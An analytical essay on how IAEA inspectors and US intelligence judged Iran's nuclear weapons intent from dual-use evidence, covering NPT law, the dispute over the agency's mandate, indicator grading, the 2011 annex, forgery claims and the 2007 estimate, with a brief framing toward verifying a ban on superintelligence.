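# Inferring weapons intent from dual-use nuclear activity, and what carries over to detecting a superintelligence aim

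## What nuclear inspectors verify, and where intent enters

Nuclear inspectors check whether states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, does most of this work. Its inspectors count, weigh and sample nuclear material. These measurements are only part of the job, because much of the equipment and research behind a nuclear weapon is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian or conventional military uses.

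One example is the exploding bridgewire detonator, which sets off a charge by sending a burst of current through a thin wire. Oil companies use it to fire charges deep inside wells because it is hard to trigger by accident. Several of them can also fire at almost the same moment, which suits an implosion bomb, where explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material from all sides. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report on Iran, acknowledged that such detonators have non-nuclear uses, "albeit few", but still listed Iran's work on them as a concern. An inspector who finds one can establish what it does, but its purpose depends on who ordered it, for which project, and what else that project was making.

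Anyone enforcing a ban on superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks) would face the same difficulty if other AI research remained lawful. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience, some of it bad, with this problem.

### Two routes to the material, and the work that comes after

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, usually in gas centrifuges that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, a briefing for the US Congress updated in October 2026. The same kind of machine can produce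 all three. Most of the enrichment effort goes into reaching the lower levels, so a state that already holds uranium at 20% or 60% needs relatively little more to reach weapons grade. A plant that lawfully makes reactor fuel therefore does much of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor as its uranium fuel burns, and chemists must then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Reactors, too, can serve both civilian and military purposes. Iran described its heavy-water reactor at Arak as a source of medical isotopes. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the original design would also have yielded plutonium well suited to weapons, and that the service knows of no evidence that Iran ever had a reprocessing plant.

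A state that has enriched uranium still has to turn it into a weapon, which is called weaponization. Technicians convert the uranium to metal, cast it and machine it into parts. Others design the surrounding shell of explosive, the detonators and the firing equipment, and test the assembly with a dense metal such as tungsten in place of the uranium. If the weapon is to go on a missile, somebody has to redesign the missile's nose. Apart from the metalwork, hardly any of this requires nuclear material.

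Weaponization can also take longer than enrichment. A US official told the Congressional Research Service in April 2022 that Iran would need about a year for the weaponization steps, and General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months" in 2023. By then, the US estimate of the time Iran needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb had fallen to as little as a week. Most of the remaining time would therefore be spent on weaponization, where inspectors' instruments have the least to measure.

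### What scales and swabs can establish

Inspectors can measure nuclear material well when it is present. At Iran's pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, IAEA inspectors verified in September 2011 that operators had fed 720.8 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas into the production machines over about nineteen months and taken out 73.7 kilograms enriched up to 20%. The inspectors also took swabs, which pick up stray uranium particles that reveal enrichment levels. The swabs helped them conclude that the plant had run as Iran had declared.

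Inspectors learned the declared purpose of a plant separately, from a questionnaire that Iran filled in. In October 2009, Iran stated that the purpose of its underground plant at Fordow was to enrich uranium up to 5%. In September 2010 it added research and development, and in June 2011 it changed the enrichment level to 20%. When inspectors visited in October 2011, they counted 174 centrifuges in each of two cascades (groups of linked machines) and 64 in a third. They could not have determined from a centrifuge count which, if any, of the three declarations was sincere.

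Even a shortfall in nuclear material does not establish its purpose. At a Tehran laboratory in August 2011, inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had declared. The difference, about 7%, was too large to ignore, but bad bookkeeping, process losses or a hidden project could each have produced it. Uranium from the same laboratory was still at issue in March 2024, when US ambassador Laura Holgate told the IAEA's Board of Governors that some metal might be unaccounted for and asked, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "to what purpose was that metal put?"

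### What the treaty forbids

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) addresses purpose in Article II and material in Article III. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or to seek or receive help in making them. Article III requires the same states to accept safeguards, under which the IAEA uses accounting, inspections and analysis to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards apply to "source or special fissionable material", which in practice means uranium, thorium and plutonium, and not to the other components of a weapon.

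The treaty doesn't define "manufacture" either. During the negotiations other governments asked the United States what the word covered, and on 10 July 1968 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He declined to offer a general definition because, he said, none could deal with every set of facts. But he did say that facts showing an activity's purpose to be the acquisition of a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". His two examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that "could only have relevance" to such a device. The Congressional Research Service prints his statement in full.

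Foster also listed activities that the United States would not treat as violations in themselves. They included enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme, provided both were under safeguards, as well as research on plutonium metal for power reactors. Foster said that placing an activity under safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether the activity was lawful.

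The test is easy to apply to a part that is useful only in a bomb, because the part itself is evidence of purpose. A bridgewire detonator has other uses. For anything with a second use, Foster's answer relies on "facts" about purpose but does not say which facts, or how many, are enough. The US State Department used the broad version of the test in 2005, when it concluded that Iran was violating Article II. It argued that one must look at the "totality of the facts", and cited the breadth of Iran's programme, the secrecy, the duplicate procurement channels and the lack of a reasonable economic case. Some experts do not accept that apparent intentions can establish a breach of Article II, and the treaty has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

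Military uses of nuclear material are not necessarily forbidden. Navies run submarines on reactor fuel and armies use depleted uranium, but neither use involves a nuclear explosive. The legal article *What's Intent Got to Do With It* points out that states have never agreed on a definition of "peaceful purpose" that would settle such cases.

### The dispute over the IAEA's mandate

If Article II covers weapons research and safeguards cover nuclear material, may the IAEA investigate weapons research that uses no such material? The dispute intensified after the IAEA published its evidence on Iran in November 2011. Within weeks, Joyner (2011) argued in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* that the agency had exceeded its powers.

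Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, bases the argument on the text of the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard contract between the IAEA and a state without nuclear weapons. Its stated "exclusive purpose" is to verify that nuclear material does not go into explosives. Joyner concludes that research on warheads is outside the inspectors' authority, and also denies that they may search for undeclared material under this agreement alone. In an exchange in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Joyner (2012) pointed to the clause under which safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Under those terms, the state declares its material and the agency checks the declaration. Without that clause, Joyner argued, inspectors could go anywhere, set any standard of proof and require a state to prove a negative, and no government would have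 signed such an agreement.

Joyner's other strong argument is that the Additional Protocol would have been unnecessary if the basic agreement had already covered undeclared activities. The IAEA and its members drew up this supplementary agreement in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to give inspectors more information and wider access so that they could look for undeclared activities. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it.

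The IAEA reads the basic agreement differently, saying that it "authorizes and requires" the agency to check that a state's declaration is both correct, meaning the declared material is what and where the state says, and complete, meaning the state has left nothing out. In support, the agency cites decisions of its Board of Governors going back to 1992. Joyner replied in a blog post, *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), that the Board had 35 of the agency's 162 members and no special authority to interpret treaties, and that one party to a contract cannot settle alone what the contract means.

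Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, made the best case for the agency. The agreement refers to safeguards on "all" nuclear material in the country, and in *“All” materials means all materials* (2012), Ford asked what "all" could mean if it covered only what a government chose to report. On Joyner's reading, Ford wrote, Iran could free its enrichment plants from inspection by deleting them from its declaration. In the final round of the exchange, *IAEA Legal Standards* (2012), Ford wrote that the basic agreement gives the agency a broader duty than it has the tools to carry out, and that the Additional Protocol supplies some of the missing tools. Andreas Persbo, the third participant, added that the basic agreement already allows "special inspections" at places a state has not declared, a power that would be unnecessary if only declared places mattered. Heinonen, Albright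 and Kittrie took the same side in *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran* (2012), as did the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

Ford and Persbo have the stronger argument about undeclared material. Ford overstates one point, though. A state that hides material breaks its promise to declare it, whatever the IAEA is allowed to investigate, and Joyner accepts that the IAEA properly found Iran in non-compliance over its earlier concealment. But under Joyner's reading, no one would be responsible for finding out whether a state was hiding material.

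The IAEA's own leadership once came close to Joyner's view on weapons research that involves no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". His February 2006 report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called the agency's authority "limited" where there was no "nexus to nuclear material". But the agency can treat weapons research as evidence about material, because somebody designing a warhead presumably expects to have nuclear material for it. The IAEA did this in 2011. It recorded that in 2008 it had been unable to show Iran any connection between an alleged uranium project and an alleged warhead project, and that it later saw documents connecting the two.

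Experience with Iran gives this approach some support. Iran had earlier maintained that certain work involved no nuclear material and so lay outside the agency's jurisdiction. New Paradigms Forum's *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, a legal history on Ford's website, recounts how inspectors found otherwise, which they could not have done without looking. The objection is that the same reasoning could open any explosives laboratory in any country to inspection, and Iran did protest that answering the agency's questions would expose its conventional arms and missile work. According to the Congressional Research Service, inspectors need no link to nuclear material to ask for access, but member states disagree about how far that right extends, and the Board is more likely to back a special inspection when the link is closer.

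In 2010 the UN Security Council reaffirmed that Iran must cooperate with the IAEA on possible military dimensions, the agency's term for signs of weapons-related work, and must give it access to the sites, equipment, people and documents it asked for. The resolution bound Iran, but Joyner argues that it could not expand the IAEA's powers, because one international organisation cannot rewrite another's mandate.

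Meanwhile, the Board's language had brought intent into the proceedings. When it found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, the Board cited failures to report material and facilities, which an accountant could check. It also cited an "absence of confidence" that Iran's programme was "exclusively for peaceful purposes" as a reason why the Security Council had a say. The Board's June 2025 finding follows the same pattern, citing a failure to cooperate as the breach and expressing alarm about the programme's purpose.

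### How the IAEA evaluates a state

For much of its history, the IAEA inspected declared facilities one by one. It now assesses the country as a whole, which it calls a state-level approach. Evaluators compare a state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, scientific publications, trade records and information from other governments to check whether they are consistent. Some members dislike this approach, and Russia in particular has urged the agency not to encroach on the rights states hold under their safeguards agreements (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

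The IAEA can sometimes reach only one of its two conclusions. In 2011 it said that Iran had diverted none of its declared material and, in the same paragraph, that it could give no credible assurance about undeclared material. Persbo pointed out in an earlier round of the exchange with Ford and Joyner that the agency reaches a similarly incomplete conclusion for more than fifty other states. The agency uses this wording to describe the limits of what inspectors could verify, not to accuse a state.

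Evaluators decide where to look by using acquisition path analysis, which lists the routes by which a particular state, given its industry, could obtain material for a bomb. The state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a hidden one or buy material abroad, and most realistic paths combine several of these. Evaluators then ask what traces each step would leave for an inspector to notice. In Iran's case, the IAEA found no sign that the country was considering reprocessing spent fuel, so it set plutonium aside and concentrated on enriched uranium and an implosion device.

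The Physical Model, a technical reference that IAEA staff and outside experts compiled in the 1990s, describes the known processes for turning uranium ore into weapons-usable material. For each process, it lists indicators: special equipment, dual-use equipment, materials, training, waste and emissions. It grades each indicator as strong, medium or weak, with a stronger grade when fewer other activities would produce it.

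Two items in the 2011 report show the difference between weak and strong indicators, though the agency might grade them differently. High-speed cameras can record a test explosion, but they are also useful to car makers and university physics departments, so buying one is a weak indicator. A document describing how to make hemispheres of enriched uranium metal is a strong one, because it is hard to think who besides a weapons maker would want it. Iran admitted having such a document but said it had come unrequested with material about centrifuges, so even a strong indicator of weapons work can leave room for argument about whether anyone meant to act on it.

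The grading has a simple logic in probability. Let *W* stand for a weapons project and *C* for an innocent one. When an observer sees a sign, the odds change as follows:

odds of *W* after the sign = odds of *W* before × (chance of the sign under *W* ÷ chance of the sign under *C*)

If every weapons project buys fast cameras and half of all comparable innocent laboratories do too, the purchase doubles the odds of a weapons project. Those odds are still low if they started at a thousand to one against. Five such signs would multiply the odds by 32, but only if they were independent of one another. A laboratory that studies explosives for ordinary military reasons will buy the cameras, switches, detonators and training courses together, so the five signs would provide little more evidence than one. The 2011 report contains no such numbers. Its evaluators weighed the signs by judgement, and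 much of the later argument about Iran concerned whether the signs were independent.

### Capability, hedging, programme, decision

People who say that a country "is pursuing the bomb" may mean any of four things, each with different evidence. Iran in the first half of 2025 shows how much the answer can depend on which meaning is intended.

*Capability* is what a state could do if it tried. It is the easiest of the four to estimate because much of it can be counted. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 60%, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at "probably less than one week". Negotiators had long used this "breakout time" as a proxy for overall capability, but it leaves out weaponization, and IAEA reports have indicated that Iran lacked a viable weapon design.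 It also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although US analysts had thought it more likely to use hidden ones.

*Hedging* is building the ability to make a weapon while leaving the decision to make one open. A state can acquire that ability as a by-product of an ordinary nuclear industry, but a hedging state wants the option, so hedging already involves a conditional intention. A hedging program can also be entirely open to inspection. *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls this danger "safeguarded proliferation", in which all the material stays under safeguards until the state decides to build a weapon. The usual evidence of hedging is a mismatch between what a state builds and what it says it needs, and the Carnegie Endowment has proposed a framework for testing this. Opinions differ on how large the mismatch must be. After the bombing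 of Iran's facilities in June 2025, the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* read Tehran's conduct as hedging, an attempt to show enough latent ability to deter further attacks while stopping short of open weaponization.

An *organised programme* is a set of people with tasks, money and a chain of command, working on the parts of a weapon. It leaves documents, purchase records and job titles, so inspectors can sometimes find it even when no nuclear material is involved. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, stated in March 2026 that as of June 2025 the agency had no information indicating a "structured systematic" Iranian programme to build a weapon. His statement does not rule out relevant work. The Congressional Research Service notes that an American assessment in early 2024 said Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for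 a testable device, and that assessments published later that year and in 2025 omit this statement.

A *decision to build* is made by whoever rules the country and may exist only in a few people's heads. It need not coincide with a programme, because a government can pay for years of weapons research without ordering a weapon, or order one and later withdraw the order. US intelligence stated in 2025 that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the programme suspended in 2003. Such a judgement rests on intelligence about what leaders have said and ordered, and inspectors cannot check it by taking swabs or weighing nuclear material.

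## Iran to 2011: organisation, procurement and the question of sources

In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building two undeclared nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Over the next two years, inspectors established that Iran had been experimenting with undeclared nuclear material since around 1980 and had separated some plutonium. These activities breached Iran's safeguards agreement, but they did not show that it wanted a bomb. *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA, recounts that in November 2003 the IAEA reported "no evidence" linking them to a weapons programme.

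In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that it said came from inside Iran. They described three projects: a process for making "green salt" (uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate in making the gas that centrifuges use), tests of high explosives, and a redesign of the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload. Journalists called the papers the "laptop documents", and the IAEA called them the "alleged studies".

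In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan to settle all the open questions. By February 2008 the agency had closed six of them, mostly in Iran's favour. The alleged studies and some related matters, including purchases by military institutes, remained open, and Iran stopped discussing them substantively after August 2008. The agency kept collecting information, and on 8 November 2011 its director general, Yukiya Amano, published the results in an annex to a routine quarterly report.

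### What the annex contains

The annex opens with a history of the investigation and an account of the agency's sources. It then covers twelve subjects, roughly in the order someone might follow to build a bomb: management and purchasing, nuclear material, explosives and calculations, preparations for a test, and fitting the device to a missile. For each subject the agency set out what it had learned, who had supplied the information (usually an unnamed "Member State") and what Iran had replied.

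This method helps an evaluator see whether scattered items fit together. It is also biased, because a list of the steps towards a bomb leaves out the steps towards other goals, such as a better conventional missile. The agency did acknowledge innocent uses item by item, and it kept its conclusion modest. It found the information "overall, credible", and wrote that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive ...", under a structured programme until the end of 2003 and perhaps in part since then.

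Micah Zenko wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the IAEA*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the annex covered every step needed for a uranium bomb and a missile to carry it, but left open whether Iran's leaders had chosen to pursue a bomb. He considered that a question of intent, which the IAEA's statute does not authorise the agency to judge. The annex presents a case that Iran had an organised programme, but it contains no order to build a weapon.

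### From the Physics Research Centre to SPND

The first organisation in the chain was the Physics Research Centre, which Iran set up in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Some member states told the agency that the centre ran an undeclared nuclear programme under an institute that coordinated research for the defence ministry. Iran confirmed the place and date but said the centre's purpose was to prepare for casualties from nuclear attacks and accidents, and to advise the ministry. It said this work ended in 1998.

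The agency attached a list of the centre's departments, which the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2011) reproduces. A centre concerned with nuclear casualties would need the health physics department and perhaps the analytical laboratory, but the departments for centrifuge enrichment, laser enrichment, uranium conversion and heavy water are much harder to explain. If the list is accurate, it counts heavily against Iran's explanation. Inspectors had little chance of checking it on the spot, because Iran completely cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004. Iran said it had to return the land to the municipality.

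The same informants said that the centre's activities passed to the AMAD Plan around the turn of the century. Its executive officer, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, ran it through an "Orchid Office", possibly named after a street in Tehran. Most of the plan's work seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003. The attachment lists numbered projects for payload design (110), payload integration (111), manufacture of components (3), enrichment (4), and uranium mining and conversion (5), along with a procurement group (117) and a health and safety project.

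According to member states, senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" in late 2003 because of the security situation in Iraq and neighbouring countries, and work stopped rather abruptly. Staff stayed on to write up what they had achieved, and workers then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little trace of the work. A government that had given up on weapons for good would have had reason to hide the evidence, but less reason to record the results first.

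Fakhrizadeh remained in charge under a new defence ministry body known as SADAT. It had at least seven centres doing openly acknowledged research for conventional military purposes, some of it with possible nuclear applications. In 2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology and merged the centres into it. One member state told the agency that in February 2011 he moved to an adjacent site to lead the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Farsi initials).

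Olli Heinonen, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2010, noted in *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran* (2011) that the agency had never before published such details of the organisation. He took the movement of staff into other military bodies, where some of the activities resumed, as a sign that the programme probably continued. But continuity of staff is ambiguous, because a government that wanted to keep a weapons team together would give its members related jobs under the same boss, while one that had abandoned the bomb would still have to employ its physicists somewhere. The agency wrote that it understood the period after 2003 less well because it had less information.

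### Why the link between two projects mattered

On its own, a uranium conversion project can be part of any civilian fuel industry, and redesigning a missile's payload chamber is ordinary work for a country with missiles. Each project has an innocent explanation that does not involve the other.

The agency argued that the green salt process (Project 5.13) and Project 111 were parts of one plan. By its reading of the documents, Project 5.13 belonged to the larger Project 5, which was to supply uranium for an undisclosed enrichment plant. Technicians would then turn the enriched uranium into metal for the warhead that Project 111 was making room for. If uranium from one project was meant for the payload of the other, very few innocent explanations remain. A shared budget or boss would be much weaker evidence, since defence ministries run many unrelated projects.

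The agency already had some evidence of this connection in May 2008, when it failed to demonstrate it to Iran. In February, Heinonen had told member states about a letter in which Project 5 forwarded plans for a pilot conversion plant to Project 111 and asked for a "technical opinion". The agency later saw further documents that it judged sufficient to establish the link. The IAEA did not describe them in the annex or identify who held them, so outsiders could not assess this inference, which had become the most important in the case.

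### Procurement

People associated with the AMAD Plan also bought, or tried to buy, equipment and training useful for developing a nuclear explosive. The IAEA discovered some of these purchases itself and heard of others from member states. It explained how each item could be used for a weapon and acknowledged that all had civilian applications. The table gives common examples of those applications.

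| Item | Use in weapons work | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast electronic switches and spark gaps | Triggering and firing detonators | Pulsed lasers, machines that break up kidney stones |
| High-speed cameras | Recording explosive experiments | Car crash tests, ballistics, university physics |
| Neutron sources | Calibrating instruments that measure neutrons | Surveying oil wells, measuring soil moisture |
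| Radiation detectors | Monitoring a plant that produces nuclear material | Hospitals, power stations, mines |
| Courses on neutron calculations and shock waves | Modelling an implosion | Reactor physics, armour and munitions |

A member state reported that in 1997 Iranian representatives had asked an institute in a nuclear-armed country for training courses on neutron calculations and on how shock waves act on metals. Iran replied in May 2008 that there was nothing to support the claim.

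An ordinary explosives laboratory might buy most of these things together, so the list was suspicious because of who the buyers were. The agency knew from its own work that some of the purchases had happened. But to connect them with a bomb, it relied on information that the buyers belonged to the AMAD Plan. The evidence is less independent than it looks, because much of that information came from the same intelligence that described the plan.

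Several member states also told the agency that ostensibly private companies had hidden the real purpose of AMAD's orders. Such concealment is some evidence of a nuclear weapons aim, but a country under export restrictions may also use front companies for conventional arms or civilian industry. According to the annex, one such company, Kimia Maadan, was a cover for AMAD's chemical engineering and also helped with purchases for the civilian Atomic Energy Organization of Iran.

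In early 2008 Iran had given inspectors a very different account. The documents it handed over, including contracts, budgets and a five-year plan, showed that the civilian organisation had founded Kimia Maadan in May 2000 to build an ore-processing plant at the Gchine uranium mine. The core staff were half a dozen people from the organisation's ore centre. The company ran into financial trouble and closed in May 2003. The IAEA found this consistent with what it already knew and declared the question of the mine no longer outstanding. A genuine civilian contract does not rule out a second, secret customer, and Heinonen later said the agency knew of other contracts. But the agency had not published them, so the public record documented the civilian role in detail and contained only an assertion of the military one.

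### What the agency had, and how it tested it

The alleged studies documentation ran to more than a thousand pages and included reports, presentation slides, videos, engineering drawings and letters, among them routine office correspondence. More than ten other member states had added procurement information, financial records, travel records of people said to be involved, and papers on safety arrangements and on manufacturing explosive parts.

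The agency added the inspection results, satellite images and publications it uses for any country. Its staff also interviewed people who had been involved, including a member of the clandestine network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology. That person told them in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive.

To assess this information, the agency compared the sources' technical content, the people and organisations they named, and their dates. It also met several times with the state that had supplied the alleged studies, and asked about the forensic tests that state had carried out and where the documents came from. In one comparison, the size and weight of parts that Iran was allegedly developing matched the figures Project 111's engineers had used for the payload. Such a match is good evidence if the agency got the two sets of figures from separate sources,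 but much weaker if one intelligence service supplied both. The annex does not identify the states, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

Consistency is also a limited test of truth. Genuine records of one programme will agree with each other, but so will forgeries by someone who has read them, and so will reports from ten governments that share intelligence. The agency called its sources independent without explaining how it had ruled out these possibilities.

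Even the agency's direct interviews did not end the argument. The agency had met a foreign explosives expert who worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, and it confirmed his stay by three separate routes. But it cited one member state for the claim that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. The journalist Gareth Porter disputed that the expert had ever worked on weapons, in an article published by Common Dreams (2011) the day after the annex appeared.

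The evidence was thinnest for the years after 2003. Slavin (2011), writing for IPS on the day the report came out, noted that only one state supported the claim of later work on a neutron initiator, a component that starts the chain reaction, and only two supported the claim of computer modelling in 2008 and 2009. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told her that the report had new details but that "the overall picture" was familiar.

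### Iran's reply and the charge of forgery

Iran responded to the alleged studies in May 2008 with a 117-page submission. It confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged and the data fabricated, focusing on flaws in form and format. That September, ElBaradei (2008) told the Board in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* that the agency had made no substantive progress on the matter.

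Iran had a fair complaint about procedure. The IAEA (2008) recorded that inspectors had shown Iranian officials electronic versions of the documents but had not given them copies, and that Iran said it could not prove forgery without copies. Iran also objected that anybody could alter electronic files.

At a meeting in Tehran that same May, the Iranian side agreed that if the information about the missile payload were true, it would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. Both sides thus accepted what the documents would mean and disagreed only about whether they were real, which is rare in a dual-use case. However, the files described a re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, and contained no drawing of a warhead. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran Dope Concerns RV Not Warhead* (2005) criticised the *New York Times* for blurring that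 distinction.

Porter made the fullest case that the documents were forged, in an article in *Middle East Policy* in the winter of 2010. He listed eight indicators of fraud, concluded that the documents "cannot possibly be authentic", and blamed Israel.

Porter's best-known argument is that the missile drawings were forged by a foreigner who didn't know Iran had redesigned the missile's nose. The drawings, dated March and April 2003, show the cone-shaped nose of the original Shahab-3, but the improved missile Iran tested in August 2004 had a nose shaped like a baby's bottle. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist, told Porter that the redesign must have begun by 2002 at the latest and that no outsider could have known of it before the test. *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (Porter, 2010) also makes this argument.

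Heinonen confirmed that the drawings showed the old shape, and suggested that Fakhrizadeh's group was not working with the missile programme, or had received its orders before the change. Porter replied that the collection also included a letter from Fakhrizadeh asking the missile makers for data. The letter weakens the idea that the group was isolated, but it doesn't rule out that the team began work with the missile Iran had while its replacement was still untested. If every forger would have drawn the old nose, and one genuine team in three would have done so too, the drawings would triple the odds of forgery, but that would still be far from proof.

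Another argument for forgery concerns the number 5.15, which the agency's list of AMAD projects assigns to the Gchine mine. Iran's records showed that the civilian atomic organisation had approved an ore plant there on 25 August 1999 under the name "project 5/15". Porter used a leaked IAEA paper to date the military programme to 2002, and concluded that a forger had borrowed a real code without knowing its history. The 2011 annex places the start of the AMAD Plan in "the late 1990s or early 2000s", which would make the gap between the plant's approval and the military programme much shorter, or eliminate it. A military programme could also have taken over a civilian project together with its number. The shared number still required an explanation, which the annex does not give.

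Porter also found it implausible that the military would design a uranium conversion process when civilian engineers were already building a conversion plant at Isfahan. This is one of his weaker points, since inspectors would be watching Isfahan and a secret programme would need uranium from a source they were not watching. Heinonen conceded that the process diagrams contained technical errors, which could have been made by a forger or by a small ore-processing company working outside its field.

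In May 2003 an engineering firm wrote to Kimia Maadan about the delivery of an industrial control system. Iran confirmed that the letter was genuine, but the American copy had handwritten notes mentioning the leadership of the missile project, and Iran's copy had none. Somebody at Kimia Maadan may have written the notes on one copy, or somebody abroad may have added them to connect a real company with a fictitious project. In the second case, the forger would still have had access to an Iranian firm's mail.

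None of the documents on the re-entry vehicle carried security markings or seals. Heinonen said that a file copied straight from the author's computer would have none, and another IAEA official said that governments often remove such marks to protect a source. Heinonen declined to say whether the agency had requested the originals. Porter took this as a clear sign that it had made no effort to check, but a refusal to answer doesn't prove that. The question was still reasonable, because in 2003 an IAEA official had needed only a few hours of internet research to expose a forged document about Iraq and uranium from Niger, once the United States finally handed over a copy.

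Porter complained in Common Dreams (2009) that the agency's reports mentioned no forensic tests. The annex partly answers this by recording that the agency questioned the supplying state about its forensics, but it mentions no tests by the agency itself.

Nobody has given a satisfactory public account of where the documents came from. Early stories described a laptop stolen from an Iranian engineer. According to later ones, an Iranian businessman was spying for Germany, and his wife smuggled the files to Turkey after he was discovered in 2003, but some of the documents date from early 2004. Karsten Voigt, a German foreign ministry official, attributed them to "an Iranian dissident group". Porter (2009), in *Report Ties Dubious Iran Nuclear Docs to Israel*, pointed to a unit that Israel's intelligence agency had created in 2003 to brief others on Iran's programme, sometimes with documents.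 Israel therefore had a motive and a possible channel, but this does not show that it forged anything. Heinonen told Porter that he had not tried to trace the documents' origin, because the suppliers wanted to protect their sources.

Porter was not alone in doubting the documents. A US Senate report quoted UN and foreign intelligence officials who had seen many of them and thought it "impossible to rule out an elaborate intelligence ruse". David Albright, a former inspector who runs a research institute in Washington, told Porter in 2008 that ElBaradei's own office considered them forgeries. Albright became one of Porter's fiercest critics, and his *In Response to Gareth Porter’s Ridiculous Attack* accused Porter of "journalistic malfeasance". As late as June 2014, Arms Control Law's *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* pointed out that respected experts had warned of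 forged evidence before Porter did.

In 2011 the IAEA replied that the documents were too numerous, too wide in scope and too complex for forgery to be likely. This argument has some force, since every additional page gives a forger another chance to make a mistake. But Iranian engineers were best placed to find such mistakes, and they had no copies to study. A better reason to doubt wholesale forgery is that information from other states covered activities well beyond those in the documents, and American intelligence had concluded, partly from other evidence, that a weapons programme had existed. The anomalies Porter pointed out justified demands for the originals, but not his certainty. The dispute was still open when the IAEA completed its assessment in 2015.

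### The American estimate of 2007

Four years before the annex, the US intelligence agencies had published an assessment of the same programme. It opened with the judgement that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on weapon design and weaponization, and covert conversion and enrichment of uranium. The definition expressly excluded Iran's declared civilian conversion and enrichment, the part of the programme that most worried American policymakers.

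The document was a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment by all the agencies. Their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons had been badly wrong, and they had since tightened their rules, requiring analysts to explain what they meant by a level of confidence. High confidence meant high-quality information, or a question whose nature allowed a solid judgement. Moderate confidence meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence meant fragmentary or doubtful information. The scope note also stated that the estimate did not assume Iran wanted the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment contrasted this with the Iraq estimate, in which analysts had assumed an intention and interpreted capabilities to fit it.

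In June 2007 a nearly final draft of the estimate still repeated the 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. New intelligence then arrived which, according to press reports that Porter cites, included intercepted conversations in which an Iranian officer complained that weapons work had stopped in 2003. Analysts worried that Iran had planted the information, so they checked it repeatedly and wrote an annex of alternative explanations. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes.

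The agencies had high confidence that Iranian military bodies were developing nuclear weapons under government direction until autumn 2003, and that the work then halted for at least several years. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which oversaw the estimate, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. All the agencies judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option open, but they said they did not know whether it intended at that time to build a weapon.

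Porter argued instead that the officials in the intercepts might have been discussing contingency plans, or the end of a debate about whether to start a programme. That is possible judging by the published excerpts, but the analysts had seen far more than the excerpts, and they gave their highest confidence rating to the judgement that weapons work had taken place.

They also judged that Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure after its secret sites were exposed. Henry Kissinger suggested that the American invasion of Iraq had frightened Tehran into restraint. The IAEA later mentioned Iraq in describing the halt order, which fits his suggestion rather well. The cause matters for predicting what Iran would do next, since fear of an invasion may fade sooner than diplomatic pressure. Critics added that if the agencies had taken four years to notice that the programme had stopped,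 they might be slow to notice a restart.

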